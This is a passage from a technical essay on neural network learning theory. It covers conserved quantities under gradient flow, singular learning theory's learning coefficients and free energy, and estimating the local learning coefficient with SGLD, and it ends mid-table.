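The direction can differ too. A third setting, a = 0.1 and b = (1, 0), also computes (0.1, 0), and its rates are 1.01 and 0.01. If the target were (2, 2), the function of the network with a = 1 would start moving with velocity (1.92, 2), almost directly towards the target. The third network's function would start with velocity (1.92, 0.02), almost parallel to the first axis.

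### What training leaves constant

These differences don't wash out. Under gradient flow, a² and |b|² both change at the rate 2c·(c* − c), so their difference

δ = a² − |b|²

stays constant. Sliding along a fibre changes δ without changing the function, but training can't change δ, so the starting point on the fibre matters throughout. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), who solve this same model exactly in *Get rich quick*, show that c and δ together determine M whenever c isn't zero. The rate along c is κ = √(δ² + 4|c|²), and the rate at right angles to it is (κ + δ)/2. Knowing the function and this one constant is therefore enough to predict the rest of the run.

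The exception at c = (0, 0) occurs when δ is negative. Then a = 0, and b has a known length but can point in any direction, so the function and δ don't determine which way c can move.

For the target (2, 0), the run that starts at a = 1 has δ = 0.99, and the run that starts at a = √0.1 has δ = 0. c₁ reaches 1 after 0.43 units of time in the first run and after 0.74 in the second. Both runs end at the target, but with a = 1.60 in the first and a = 1.41 in the second.

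When several functions have zero loss on the training data, δ also affects which of them training finds. For example, the two cues might always agree in training (x₁ = x₂), with a desired output of 2x₁. Training from a = 1, b = (0.1, 0) then ends at c = (1.07, 0.93), while training from a = 0.1, b = (1, 0) ends at c = (1.55, 0.45). On the input (1, −1), both networks output 0.1 before training, but afterwards the first outputs 0.14 and the second outputs 1.09. The starting networks agreed on every possible input, so nobody could have predicted this difference by testing their behaviour beforehand.

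δ stays exactly constant only under gradient flow. A finite step changes it slightly. For example, the gradient descent step from a = 1, b = (1, 1) to a = 1, b = (1.1, 0.9) changes δ from −1 to −1.02. Weight decay shrinks a² and |b|² in the same proportion, so it moves δ towards zero.

### Several hidden units

With more hidden units, the function and a few constants may no longer determine M. Kunin and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, M is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Each term depends on that unit's contribution to the function and on its δ, but we can determine only the sum of these contributions from the function.

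For example, a version of the small model with two hidden units computes zero when all its weights are zero. M is then zero, so training never starts. The model also computes zero when one unit contributes (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), with a = 1 in both. Each unit has δ = 0 in both cases, but in the second case the rates are 4 and 2.

For some starting weights, the total is still enough to determine the next step of training. Researchers have long known this for linear networks with balanced layers, where the conserved differences are zero. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, extend it to a wider class of "relaxed balanced" starting weights.

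Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, argues that such starting points are exceptional in wide networks. The theorem covers two-layer linear networks with more hidden units than either inputs or outputs. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one the function does not determine M along the path of gradient flow for every smooth loss, unless the network has just one input and one output. This doesn't rule out a good approximation, or an exact description for one particular loss. Tao discloses in the preprint that AI tools helped develop and check the arguments, and that these checks don't amount to verification by human experts, so the theorem is best treated as provisional.

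Nonlinear networks also have conserved quantities. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) finds one for each hidden unit in networks with a single input. This quantity and a reduced description of the unit together determine the unit's original weights. For deep ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues show that a flow in fewer variables exists for a dense set of starting points. These variables are products of weights along paths through the network, and they still contain more detail than the function.

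### Visible and invisible overlaps

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its output depends on past inputs as well as the current one. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) work out which properties of such a network's weights affect its function and which affect only its learning.

Their simplest network is linear and has N neurons, one input and one output. Its weights form four vectors of length N. The vector m carries the input to the neurons, and z combines their activity into the output. The other two, u and v, define the feedback: v combines the neurons' activity into a single number, and u sends that number back to them. The network is called rank-one because its feedback passes through this single number.

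The overlap of two vectors is the average product of their matching entries. Four overlaps determine the function:

- z with m, for input that goes straight to the output;
- v with m, for input that enters the feedback loop;
- v with u, for the loop's effect on itself;
- z with u, for what the loop sends to the output.

Ger and Barak call these overlaps loss-visible. The function depends on the second and fourth only through their product. Learning depends on all the loss-visible overlaps and on six loss-invisible ones: m with u, z with v, and each of the four vectors with itself, which gives its squared length. For example, the rate at which the overlap of z with m responds to its own slope contains the sum of the squared lengths of z and m, much as a² + |b|² appears in the small model.

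The ten overlaps form a closed system, so their current values determine how all ten change. Ger and Barak checked this on a network with 500 neurons and 2,000 weights, which learned to reproduce a filter whose response to a brief pulse decays exponentially. The equations for the ten overlaps predicted the network's loss curve accurately, while gradient descent directly on the four visible overlaps gave a different curve.

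Ger and Barak then built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When both networks started training on the filter task, their outputs diverged, and one loss curve had a long plateau that the other lacked. They suggest using learning in this way to probe brain circuits that behave alike.

They also describe the networks' hidden activity as indistinguishable, but this is true only of the amounts of m and u in it. Each network's neural activity is a mixture of the vectors m and u, and u had a different length in the two networks. Someone could therefore tell the networks apart without any training by recording every neuron, but not by recording only the outputs.

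### Can the invisible overlaps remember?

If the invisible overlaps affect future learning, they might also preserve traces of past learning. To test this, Ger and Barak trained a network on task A, then task B, then A again. The tasks used filters with decay rates of 0.2 and 0.4. Under ordinary gradient descent with small steps, all ten overlaps returned to their values after the first round of A, so the network kept no record of B.

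Ger and Barak explain this by a conserved matrix, zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ, which plays the role of δ. That matrix can't explain the result alone, because it puts only four independent constraints on the ten overlaps, so fixing the four visible ones would still leave two free. In an appendix, they complete the explanation with a symmetry of the filter task. Without that symmetry, a network might well keep a trace of task B. Tao's theorem, if correct, supports the same conclusion, because this network's loss depends on the product of two wide factors.

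When Ger and Barak added random noise to the target outputs, the conserved matrix began to drift. The invisible overlaps also changed, with the squared length of u falling, while the visible ones mostly stayed the same. This shows that the weights can keep changing after the function has settled. It is weaker evidence of memory, since noise that always pushes the weights the same way would tend to erase traces of earlier tasks. The case was clearer with the Adam optimiser, where the invisible overlaps settled at new values after the return to task A, without any added noise.

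Nonlinear networks seem to keep traces more easily. With an S-shaped activation function, the squared lengths of m and u and their overlap also affect the output, so only three overlaps remain invisible. Ger and Barak started with ten pairs of identical networks and trained one network in each pair to remember the sign of the last input pulse and the other to average a noisy signal. Both networks then learned to imitate the same third network. After Ger and Barak added a little noise to the overlaps, a simple classifier could still use the invisible ones to tell which task a network had learned first, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones.

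That experiment used the ten equations rather than full networks, and those equations assume that the weights keep a Gaussian distribution. In separate tests with larger steps or Adam, the distribution changed and the equations stopped matching the networks. The classifier was also trained and tested on only 20 networks. The result shows that the equations allow memory, but not how much memory an ordinary trained network would have.

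### The closure problem

Tracking M along with the error is enough in the small model, because a² and bbᵀ change at rates that depend only on c and the target. In general it isn't enough, because the change in M depends on the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, whose change depends on the third derivatives, and so on. Zhang and colleagues call this the closure problem.

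Two networks that compute the same function can train differently, even with only one input and three weights in a row, f(x) = w₁w₂w₃x. The weights (√2, √2, ½) and (0.64, 0.64, 2.41) both give f(x) = x. Both also give M = 5, where M is the sum of the squared derivatives of w₁w₂w₃ with respect to each weight. If the target is 2x, the two functions therefore start changing at the same speed. But M initially grows at a rate of 17 in the first network and 26.6 in the second, so their speeds soon differ.

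Training noise randomly jitters the weights. Because the outputs are curved functions of the weights, this jitter shifts the outputs on average, by an amount that depends on the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the weights. This shift, called the Itô correction, can differ between networks with the same error and the same M.

Zhang and colleagues don't try to follow the whole series of derivatives. They keep e and M, and average the correction over all the weights compatible with them. With M held fixed, the part of the motion that depends only on e and M would settle into a Gaussian distribution over errors. The averaged correction changes that distribution, and Zhang and colleagues define the multiplicity Ω as the factor by which it does so. The long-run probability of an error e is then proportional to exp(−F/σ²), with

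F = ½ e·M⁻¹e − σ² log Ω(e),

where σ² is the strength of the noise. They interpret Ω as the number of weight settings that compute a function, weighted by how often training visits each one. It resembles the volume of weights in Bayesian theory, but it also depends on the optimiser and the noise.

Zhang and colleagues write B for the matrix that measures how sharply log Ω curves downward as the function changes, scaled by σ². B has small values in the directions of function space where Ω falls slowly. Their main result is that one term in the free energy, ½σ² log det(I + MB), favours fast learning in those directions. Suppose M has rates 10 and 1, and B has values 1 and 0.1. Pairing the rate of 10 with the value 0.1 gives a determinant of 2 × 2 = 4. Pairing it with the value 1 gives 11 × 1.1 = 12.1, so the term is larger.

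They argue that ReLU networks make smooth changes more easily, because these require less rearrangement of the places where the function bends. In one dimension, their bound on the difficulty of producing a wave grows with the fourth power of its frequency, so doubling the frequency raises the bound sixteenfold. This would help explain why networks learn smooth functions first, provided that the contributions of the many bends are statistically regular.

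The theory assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction of function space that the weights can affect. Training comes close to this if each step uses a fresh example with independent random noise on its label, and the variance of that noise is much larger than the network's squared errors. In ordinary minibatch training on a fixed dataset, however, each example contributes noise in proportion to its squared error, so the noise disappears once the fit is exact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred pairing may then differ. They also hold the optimiser's settings fixed, which excludes learning-rate schedules and the changing internal state of Adam.

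Even where the assumptions hold, the remedy addresses a different problem from the one in the small model. Ω is defined as whatever the Gaussian leaves out, so the equations include the missing information but don't show how to calculate it from the weights. An average over all the networks that compute a function can't be used to predict what one of them will do next. Two networks with different values of δ move differently even without noise, so the difference can't be due to the preference for certain directions, which vanishes as the noise goes to zero.

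### When the function is enough

The function does determine the next step if M never changes and is the same for every network under comparison. Very wide networks can approach this condition. As Kunin and colleagues recount, Jacot and co-authors showed in 2018 that, in the infinite-width limit, M converges to a value that doesn't depend on the random initial weights. Researchers call this the kernel or lazy regime because the weights hardly move during training, and M stays fixed in the equation de/dt = −Me.

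The small model also has a lazy regime. With a = 10 and b = (0.01, 0), it computes (0.1, 0) and learns at rates of almost exactly 100 along both axes. When it reaches the target (2, 0), the rates are 100.08 and 100.04. They barely change because a starts so large that a small change in b produces nearly all of the change in the output.

Networks in this regime keep the features they started with, which is often a disadvantage. Chizat and co-authors found that scaling up a finite network's output enough makes it lazy, but that lazy networks often do worse on new data. But in nonlinear networks, a large positive δ need not make training lazy. Kunin and colleagues found that if the initial weights are small overall and early layers learn faster than later ones, the hidden units can quickly change which inputs they respond to. This imbalance also shortened the delay before networks generalised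 in modular arithmetic.

Outside the kernel regime, an exact description needs a closed set of summary variables, such as c and δ in the small model or the ten overlaps in the linear recurrent network. If every run starts with the same values of the variables that the function doesn't determine, the function may still be enough to tell the runs apart. Two small models that both start with δ = 0 and compute the same nonzero function will keep computing the same function as each other under gradient flow, whatever the signs of their weights. Using the same method to choose initial weights may therefore partly explain why different runs so often follow similar paths through prediction space.

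## What singular learning theory says about degenerate minima

If we drew a network's weights at random instead of training them, the chance of landing close to the lowest possible loss would depend on the volume of weight space near the minimum. This volume differs enormously between minima. Singular learning theory describes how it shrinks as we require the loss to be closer to its minimum, and what this implies for a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights instead of following a path through them.

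### How volume shrinks near a minimum

Write K for the excess loss of a setting, its expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss available. Choose a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and let V(ε) be the probability that a random draw has K below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more volume remains close to the minimum.

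In a regular model, the minimum is a single point and the loss curves upwards in every direction. The weights with K below ε fill a small ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √ε. With d parameters, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. When m = 1, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance ε is halved. For a regular model with ten parameters, that is five bits, because the volume falls by a factor of 32.

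The excess loss K = a²b² is zero wherever a or b is zero, so its minima form a cross. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the share of settings with K below ε is √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares this function with three others on the same square.

| Excess loss K | Where K is zero | λ | m | Share of the square with K below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | One point | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
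| a⁴ + b⁴ | One point | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9% |
| a²b² | The two axes | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| a²b⁴ | The two axes | 1/4 | 1 | 19% |

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, surveys the theory, most of which is his own work, and gives a rule for reading off λ and m when K is a product of powers. If K contains the factor u²ᵏ and the prior contributes a factor uʰ, u has the score (h + 1)/(2k). The lowest score is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. For a²b², both variables have score 1/2, so m = 2. For a²b⁴, the scores are 1/2 and 1/4, so b alone determines λ. Most loss functions aren't products, but Hironaka's 1964 theorem implies that a change of coordinates can turn any analytic K into products, one region at a time. Finding those coordinates is hard, so mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few types of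 network.

### Volumes in the small model

For the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), let the prior draw a evenly from −1 to 1 and b evenly from the disc of radius one. The function's coefficients, c = ab, then have length at most one, so the earlier target (2, 0) is out of reach. For a fixed a, c is spread evenly over a disc of radius |a|, with density 1/(πa²). Averaging over a gives the density of c:

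(1/π)(1/|c| − 1).

This density grows without limit as c approaches zero. The probability that a random draw lands within a distance r of the zero function is 2r − r², which is 0.0199 for r = 0.01. For a function of length 1/2, the density is 1/π, and the probability of landing within 0.01 of it is about 0.0001. A random draw is therefore about 200 times as likely to land that close to the zero function.

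Since the loss is half the squared distance, a tolerance of ε allows a distance of up to √(2ε). The volume is about 2√(2ε) if the target is the zero function and about 2ε if the target has length 1/2. So λ is 1/2 for the zero function and 1 for the other function, with m = 1 in both cases. The loss over function space is the same round bowl for either target, so the difference in λ comes only from how much of weight space maps to the functions around each target.

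The extra volume favours the zero function only if the prior doesn't cancel it. If the prior density of a were proportional to a² instead of constant, the density of c would be (3/π)(1 − |c|), with no spike at zero, and λ would be 1 for both functions. Watanabe gives a similar warning about Jeffreys' prior, a standard default in Bayesian statistics. It vanishes at singularities, and in singular models it gives a λ of at least d/2.

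### One function with two coefficients

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent, but with the volume measured only in a small ball around one setting of the weights. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC during training.

The fibre over the zero function consists of the plane a = 0 and the line b = (0, 0), and the excess loss is K = ½a²|b|². Near a point on the plane where b isn't zero, |b| hardly changes, so K behaves like a². Only one weight has to be small to keep K small, so the LLC is 1/2. Near a point on the line where a isn't zero, K behaves like |b|², so both entries of b have to be small and the LLC is 1. The network computes the same function at both points, so the LLC depends on the weights and can't be worked out from the function alone.

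Lin (2010) proves in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that the function's own learning coefficient is the smallest LLC on its fibre. As the tolerance shrinks, the most degenerate part of the fibre comes to hold most of the prior probability near the function. In the small model, networks within 0.01 of the zero function have a total prior probability of 0.0199, of which only 0.0001 comes from networks with |a| above 1/2. Nearly every random network close to the zero function has a small a and a b of ordinary size.

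But on the fibre over (2, 0), the LLC is 1 everywhere, even though the sharpness varies. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a limited factor, which affects C but not the exponent. Rescaling is such a change, so it can't make one point on the hyperbola more degenerate than another. In the fibre over zero, no such change could carry the plane onto the line.

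Rescaling the weights leaves the exponent unchanged, but it changes the volume around a parameter setting at any fixed tolerance. Comparing volumes therefore has the same problem as comparing sharpness.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data, then normalises the result to get the posterior. Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the data, as it is for cross-entropy and, up to a constant, for half the squared error if the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance one. After n examples, the probability of a setting with excess loss K has been multiplied by about exp(−nK) relative to the best settings.

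Settings with K well below 1/n have therefore lost almost nothing, and settings with K well above 1/n have almost disappeared. The surviving share of the prior is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole gives the data, so

F ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

Here w₀ is a best setting of the weights, and Lₙ(w₀) is its average loss on the n examples. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the precise theorem, in which the remaining error doesn't grow with n. For a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians use to compare models. In the small model with 10,000 examples, the penalty is 4.6 if the target is zero and 9.2 if it is any other function the model can represent.

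The formula also predicts how well the learner does on new data. To predict the next output, a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on that example equals the expected rise in F from n to n + 1 examples. Part of this loss comes from noise that no model could predict. If the model can represent the true function, the rest is about λ/n, because adding one example increases λ log n by about that much. With 1,000 examples, the small model's expected error is 0.0005 for the zero function and 0.001 for the others, compared with 0.0015 for a regular model with three parameters. If the model can't represent the true function, the error also includes the excess loss of its best approximation.

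These results have several conditions:

- The weights lie in a bounded region, and the examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The log-probability of the data is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The corner in ReLU violates this.
- All the best settings give the same predictions.
- The mean square of the difference in log-probability between a setting and the best ones is at most a fixed multiple of its excess loss.

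The last two assumptions hold automatically if the network can compute the true function, but they may fail if it can't. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs can't copy both inputs. It can copy either input and ignore the other, and these two functions have the same loss. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumptions are for real data. They also point out that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and mathematicians have found coefficients for some ReLU networks.

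A harder limitation is that the sample size n has to be large for the model. Watanabe remarks that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

### How the preferred valley depends on the amount of data

If weight space contains several separate valleys, each has its own free energy. For valley k, with lowest loss Lₖ and learning coefficient λₖ, it is roughly

nLₖ + λₖ log n.

The posterior probability of a valley is proportional to the exponential of minus its free energy, so the valley with the lowest free energy gets nearly all of the probability. Free energy depends on a valley's volume as well as its height Lₖ, whereas the loss landscape includes only height. The importance of volume relative to height depends on n.

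Suppose one valley has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, and another has no excess loss and λ = 50. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, near n = 43,000. With less data, more of the posterior probability lies in the valley with the higher loss. The switch is abrupt. By this formula, the odds are more than ten billion to one in favour of the first valley at 40,000 examples, and about two billion to one in favour of the second at 45,000. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, and these can move the crossover. If they differed by a constant 10 between the two valleys, the crossover would shift by about 1,100 examples.

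Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition and warns that the valley where the posterior concentrates isn't always the one that predicts best. In this example, a Bayesian learner confined to the first valley would have an expected error of 0.01 + 10/n, and one confined to the second would have an expected error of 50/n. The second error is lower above 4,000 examples. At 20,000 examples the errors would be 0.0105 and 0.0025, yet the posterior is still almost entirely in the first valley.

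In Waddington's drawing, the marble would have to cross a ridge to change valleys. The Bayesian posterior can shift from one valley to another as the number of training examples, rather than training steps, increases. The valleys themselves stay where they are, and the height of the ridge between them has no effect on the result. Gradient descent does have to travel through the landscape, and it may not end up in the valley where the posterior is concentrated.

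### What curvature misses

The older approximation for the free energy of a valley uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

F ≈ nLₙ + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H.

Flatter valleys have a smaller Hessian determinant, so their free energy is lower. But if even one eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Lau and colleagues therefore call this measure of flatness ill-defined for neural networks.

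One possible correction is to count only the r directions in which the loss curves upwards and set λ = r/2. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) state in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* that this is correct if the second-order approximation of the excess loss is exact. In the fibre over the small model's zero function, it gives the right LLC everywhere except at the origin. All second derivatives are zero there, so the formula gives 0, but the LLC is 1/2.

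A three-weight network from Watanabe's 2012 paper shows the error at more ordinary points. With weights a, b and s, its excess loss is

K = (ab + s)² + a²b⁴.

The loss is zero on two lines, one where a = s = 0 and one where b = s = 0. On the first line, away from b = 0, small changes to the weights can alter both ab + s and ab² to first order. Each term contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is 1. On the second line, away from a = 0, ab + s also contributes 1/2, but ab² changes only with the square of b. It therefore adds a fourth power of b to the loss and contributes only 1/4. The LLC there is 3/4, which is also the network's learning coefficient. Half the number of curved directions there is 1/2, and half the number of weights is 3/2.

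For a minimum with d parameters and r curved directions, λ lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4. Each of the other d − r directions adds nothing if the loss is completely flat along it, and at most 1/4 if the loss rises as a fourth power. With a million weights and 1,000 curved directions, λ could be anywhere from 500 to about 250,000.

The loss may also rise through a whole series of powers. Take a network of ten tanh units without biases, f(x) = u₁tanh(v₁x) + … + u₁₀tanh(v₁₀x), and let the target be zero. Expanded in powers of x, the function is x times the sum of the uᵢvᵢ, plus multiples of x³ times the sum of the uᵢvᵢ³, and so on through the odd powers. We can estimate how much volume has a loss below ε in three steps:

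1. Let all ten incoming weights have a size of about δ. A random draw does this with a probability of about δ¹⁰.
2. Choose δ so that δ⁷ = √ε. The x⁷ term and all later ones are then small enough whatever the outgoing weights are.
3. The outgoing weights still have to cancel the terms in x, x³ and x⁵. The probabilities of this are about √ε/δ, √ε/δ³ and √ε/δ⁵, or δ⁶, δ⁴ and δ².

Their product is δ²², which is ε^(11/7). So λ is at most about 1.57, compared with 10 for a regular model with the same 20 weights. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) proves an upper bound that gives the same number here. For networks with a single input, the bound equals the exact coefficients calculated in earlier work. With more inputs, the true coefficient can be lower than the bound.

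### Symmetries that favour no solution

A continuous symmetry lowers λ, but by the same amount for every solution if it acts in the same way everywhere. The small model has three weights and one direction of rescaling, so λ is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for every nonzero function. An attention head of width 64 has 8,192 free directions, which lower λ by 4,096 for every function that the head computes without further redundancy. These symmetries therefore don't make a Bayesian learner favor one of these functions over another.

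Swaps and sign flips multiply the volume by the number of copies, which changes the constant C but not the exponent. For a layer of ten tanh units, the 3.7 billion copies lower the free energy by 22, but they do so for every function that needs all ten units. Only redundancy that is limited to certain settings, such as the extra freedom in b when a = 0, can favour one function over another.

Kohn and colleagues identify those settings in networks whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power. Every setting of such a network is singular because of rescaling, so they look for critical points of the parameter-to-function map, where its derivative has even lower rank than usual. If the power is large enough, these are exactly the settings at which some unit is inactive or duplicates another, so a smaller network could compute the same function. For a network with one hidden layer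 of ten units and at most ten outputs, their proof requires a power above 810. They interpret the result as a form of Occam's razor because a lower rank tends to go with a lower coefficient. The two correspond exactly only when the second-order approximation is exact.

"Simple" here means easy for this particular model to represent. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1,

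f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for f₁ and only 1/16 for f₂. If the two functions are a distance of one apart, 56 percent of all values of w give a function within 0.01 of the lookup table, and 0.13 percent give one within 0.01 of the identity. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, because the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They hope that in neural networks a low coefficient goes with simplicity in a more general sense, but this remains a conjecture.

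### Singular weights and singular functions

To avoid these complications, one could work in function space, where each fibre becomes a single point, but Watanabe objects that the neighbourhood of such a point can have infinitely many dimensions. For example, a network with one tanh unit, f(x) = u·tanh(vx), computes zero if u = 0, whatever v is. Increasing u slightly from zero moves the function in the direction of tanh(vx). This direction is different for every positive v, and no finite set of directions spans them all. So although the network has only two weights, the functions it can compute near the zero function don't fit into any finite-dimensional flat space.

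The shape of the neuromanifold, the set of functions that a network can compute, also does not reliably indicate λ. A network with one squaring unit, f(x) = a(bx)², computes the multiples of x², which form a straight line that is smooth everywhere. Yet when the target is the zero function, the excess loss is proportional to a²b⁴, so λ is 1/4, whereas λ is 1/2 for every other function on the line. Graziani (2026) gives this example in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*.

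The reverse can also happen. Most of the singular points that mathematicians had found on neuromanifolds were functions that a smaller network could compute. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that others exist, where every unit is active and none duplicates another. The smallest of the main examples has two inputs x and y, two hidden layers with two squaring units each, and two outputs:

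(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

One way to compute them is to square x and y, form the sum and the difference of the results, and square again. Another way is to square x + y and x − y, combine the results into x² + y² and 2xy, and square those. The second output is then the difference of the two squares, because

(x² + y²)² − (2xy)² = (x² − y²)².

The two versions compute the same function, but no rescaling or reordering of the units turns one into the other. A third way to compute it requires complex weights. Small changes to the weights of each version produce a smooth, eight-dimensional sheet of functions, and the two sheets cross at the shared function.

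The crossing is a singular point of the neuromanifold, but it doesn't lower the learning coefficient λ. The network has 12 weights and four directions of rescaling, so a typical function has λ = (12 − 4)/2 = 4. Graziani proves that λ is also 4 at the crossing. Each sheet contributes a volume proportional to ε⁴, and adding the two volumes changes the constant but not the exponent. More generally, λ keeps its typical value at such a singularity if the derivative of the parameter-to-function map has full rank at every real weight setting in the allowed region that computes the function. If the rank drops at one of those settings inside the region, λ is lower.

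Two one-weight models from earlier show the difference. The functions (t² − 1)x₁ + (t³ − t)x₂ form a curve that crosses itself at the zero function, which the model reaches at both t = −1 and t = 1. Near either value the excess loss grows as the square of the change in t, so λ is 1/2, as it is elsewhere on the curve. The functions w²x₁ + w³x₂ form a curve with a cusp at the zero function, where the excess loss grows as w⁴ and λ falls to 1/4. Marchetti and colleagues argued that the geometry of the neuromanifold favours singular functions. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, this is true of the cusp but not of the crossing.

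## Degeneracy measured during training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is hard to calculate exactly, so researchers who track it through training use estimates. The usual estimator randomly disturbs a network's weights and measures how much the loss rises. Several studies also record the network's outputs, which lets us compare weight space and prediction space during the same run.

### How the estimator works

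Near a minimum w*, the volume of weights with excess loss K below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If we draw weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−tK), where t is a positive number, the density of K is proportional to K^(λ−1)exp(−tK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives λ.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, apply this idea in four steps:

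1. Define a probability density around w*, proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²). Lₙ is the average loss on n examples, and nβ plays the role of t. The number γ sets the strength of a tether to w*.
2. Start at w* and take many small steps. With step size ε, each step subtracts (ε/2)[nβ∇L + γ(w − w*)] from the weights, where ∇L is the slope of the loss on a random batch, and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε.
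3. Average the loss over the steps and over several independent chains of steps.
4. Compute λ̂ = nβ(average sampled loss − Lₙ(w*)).

The density in step 1 is a localised tempered posterior. It is tempered because the inverse temperature β weakens the data's influence, and localised because of the tether. The sampling method in step 2 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

The step size and the tether both need tuning. If the steps are too large, the estimates diverge, and if they are too small, the chain doesn't explore enough. If the tether is too weak, the chain can move to a better solution, which makes the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues also use the same random noise at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). This gives smoother curves, but it can't remove an error that all the checkpoints share.

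### Temperature and tether

The estimate approaches the true coefficient as n grows if β is proportional to 1/log n. With 13 million examples, the standard choice β = 1/log n gives an nβ of about 790,000. Hoogland and colleagues used 21.7 for their language models because larger values require steps too small for sampling to be practical.

With the lower value, the estimate describes the response to a large disturbance, whereas the true LLC describes the limit of tiny rises in loss. An estimate of 100, the order of magnitude they plot for their two-layer language model, means that the sampled networks' average loss is 4.6 higher than the checkpoint's. Guessing evenly among the model's 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and predicts) gives a loss of only 8.5, so the sampled networks must have lost most of what they had learned.

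The tether also lowers the estimate. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the true contribution to the LLC is ½, but the estimator counts only

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

For the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) with target (2, 0), the LLC is 1 at every zero-loss setting. With the values Hoogland and colleagues chose for the two-layer language model, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the LLC estimate would be about 0.35 at a = 1, b = (2, 0) and 0.96 at a = 10, b = (0.2, 0). This rescaling nearly triples the estimate without changing the LLC.

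The bias can be very large in a network with many parameters. A million directions with a curvature of 0.01 should contribute 500,000 to the LLC, but with these settings they add only about 1,080. The estimate is therefore closer to a count of the stiff directions than to the exact coefficient. Comparing estimates within a single run, with fixed settings, is safer than interpreting their absolute size, though a change in the scale of the weights can still affect the comparison.

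### Tests of the samplers

Even with well-chosen settings, no theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the loss's slope can grow with distance. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, break that limit because their squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, where N is the number of layers.

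The steps can diverge when a weight is large. Suppose each step subtracts 0.01w³ from a single weight w, as a gradient step would for a loss proportional to w⁴. From w = 10, the weight moves to 0, but from w = 15 it overshoots to about −19, then 47, then −1,000. A tether makes such large weights unlikely, but the samples near w* could still be wrong.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD with a more computationally intensive method that evaluates each proposed step and sometimes rejects it. It reports that the two methods gave matching estimates for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is reassuring about SGLD, but the network was tiny, and agreement between two samplers doesn't establish that their estimates are correct.

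Deep linear networks allow a stricter test, because Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to compare five samplers on models of up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that sampling can recover useful information about local geometry despite the missing theoretical guarantees. A sampler that does well on this benchmark could still fail on transformers, which have nonlinearities that deep linear networks lack.

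### Five stages in a language model

In the first version of their transformer study, Hoogland and colleagues placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off. They also looked for "forms" in the path of the network's outputs. A form is a point in prediction space that the path reaches at a cusp or seems to circle, at the same moment in every two-dimensional view.

The table gives the results for the language model.

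| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed | Nearby form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone | None |
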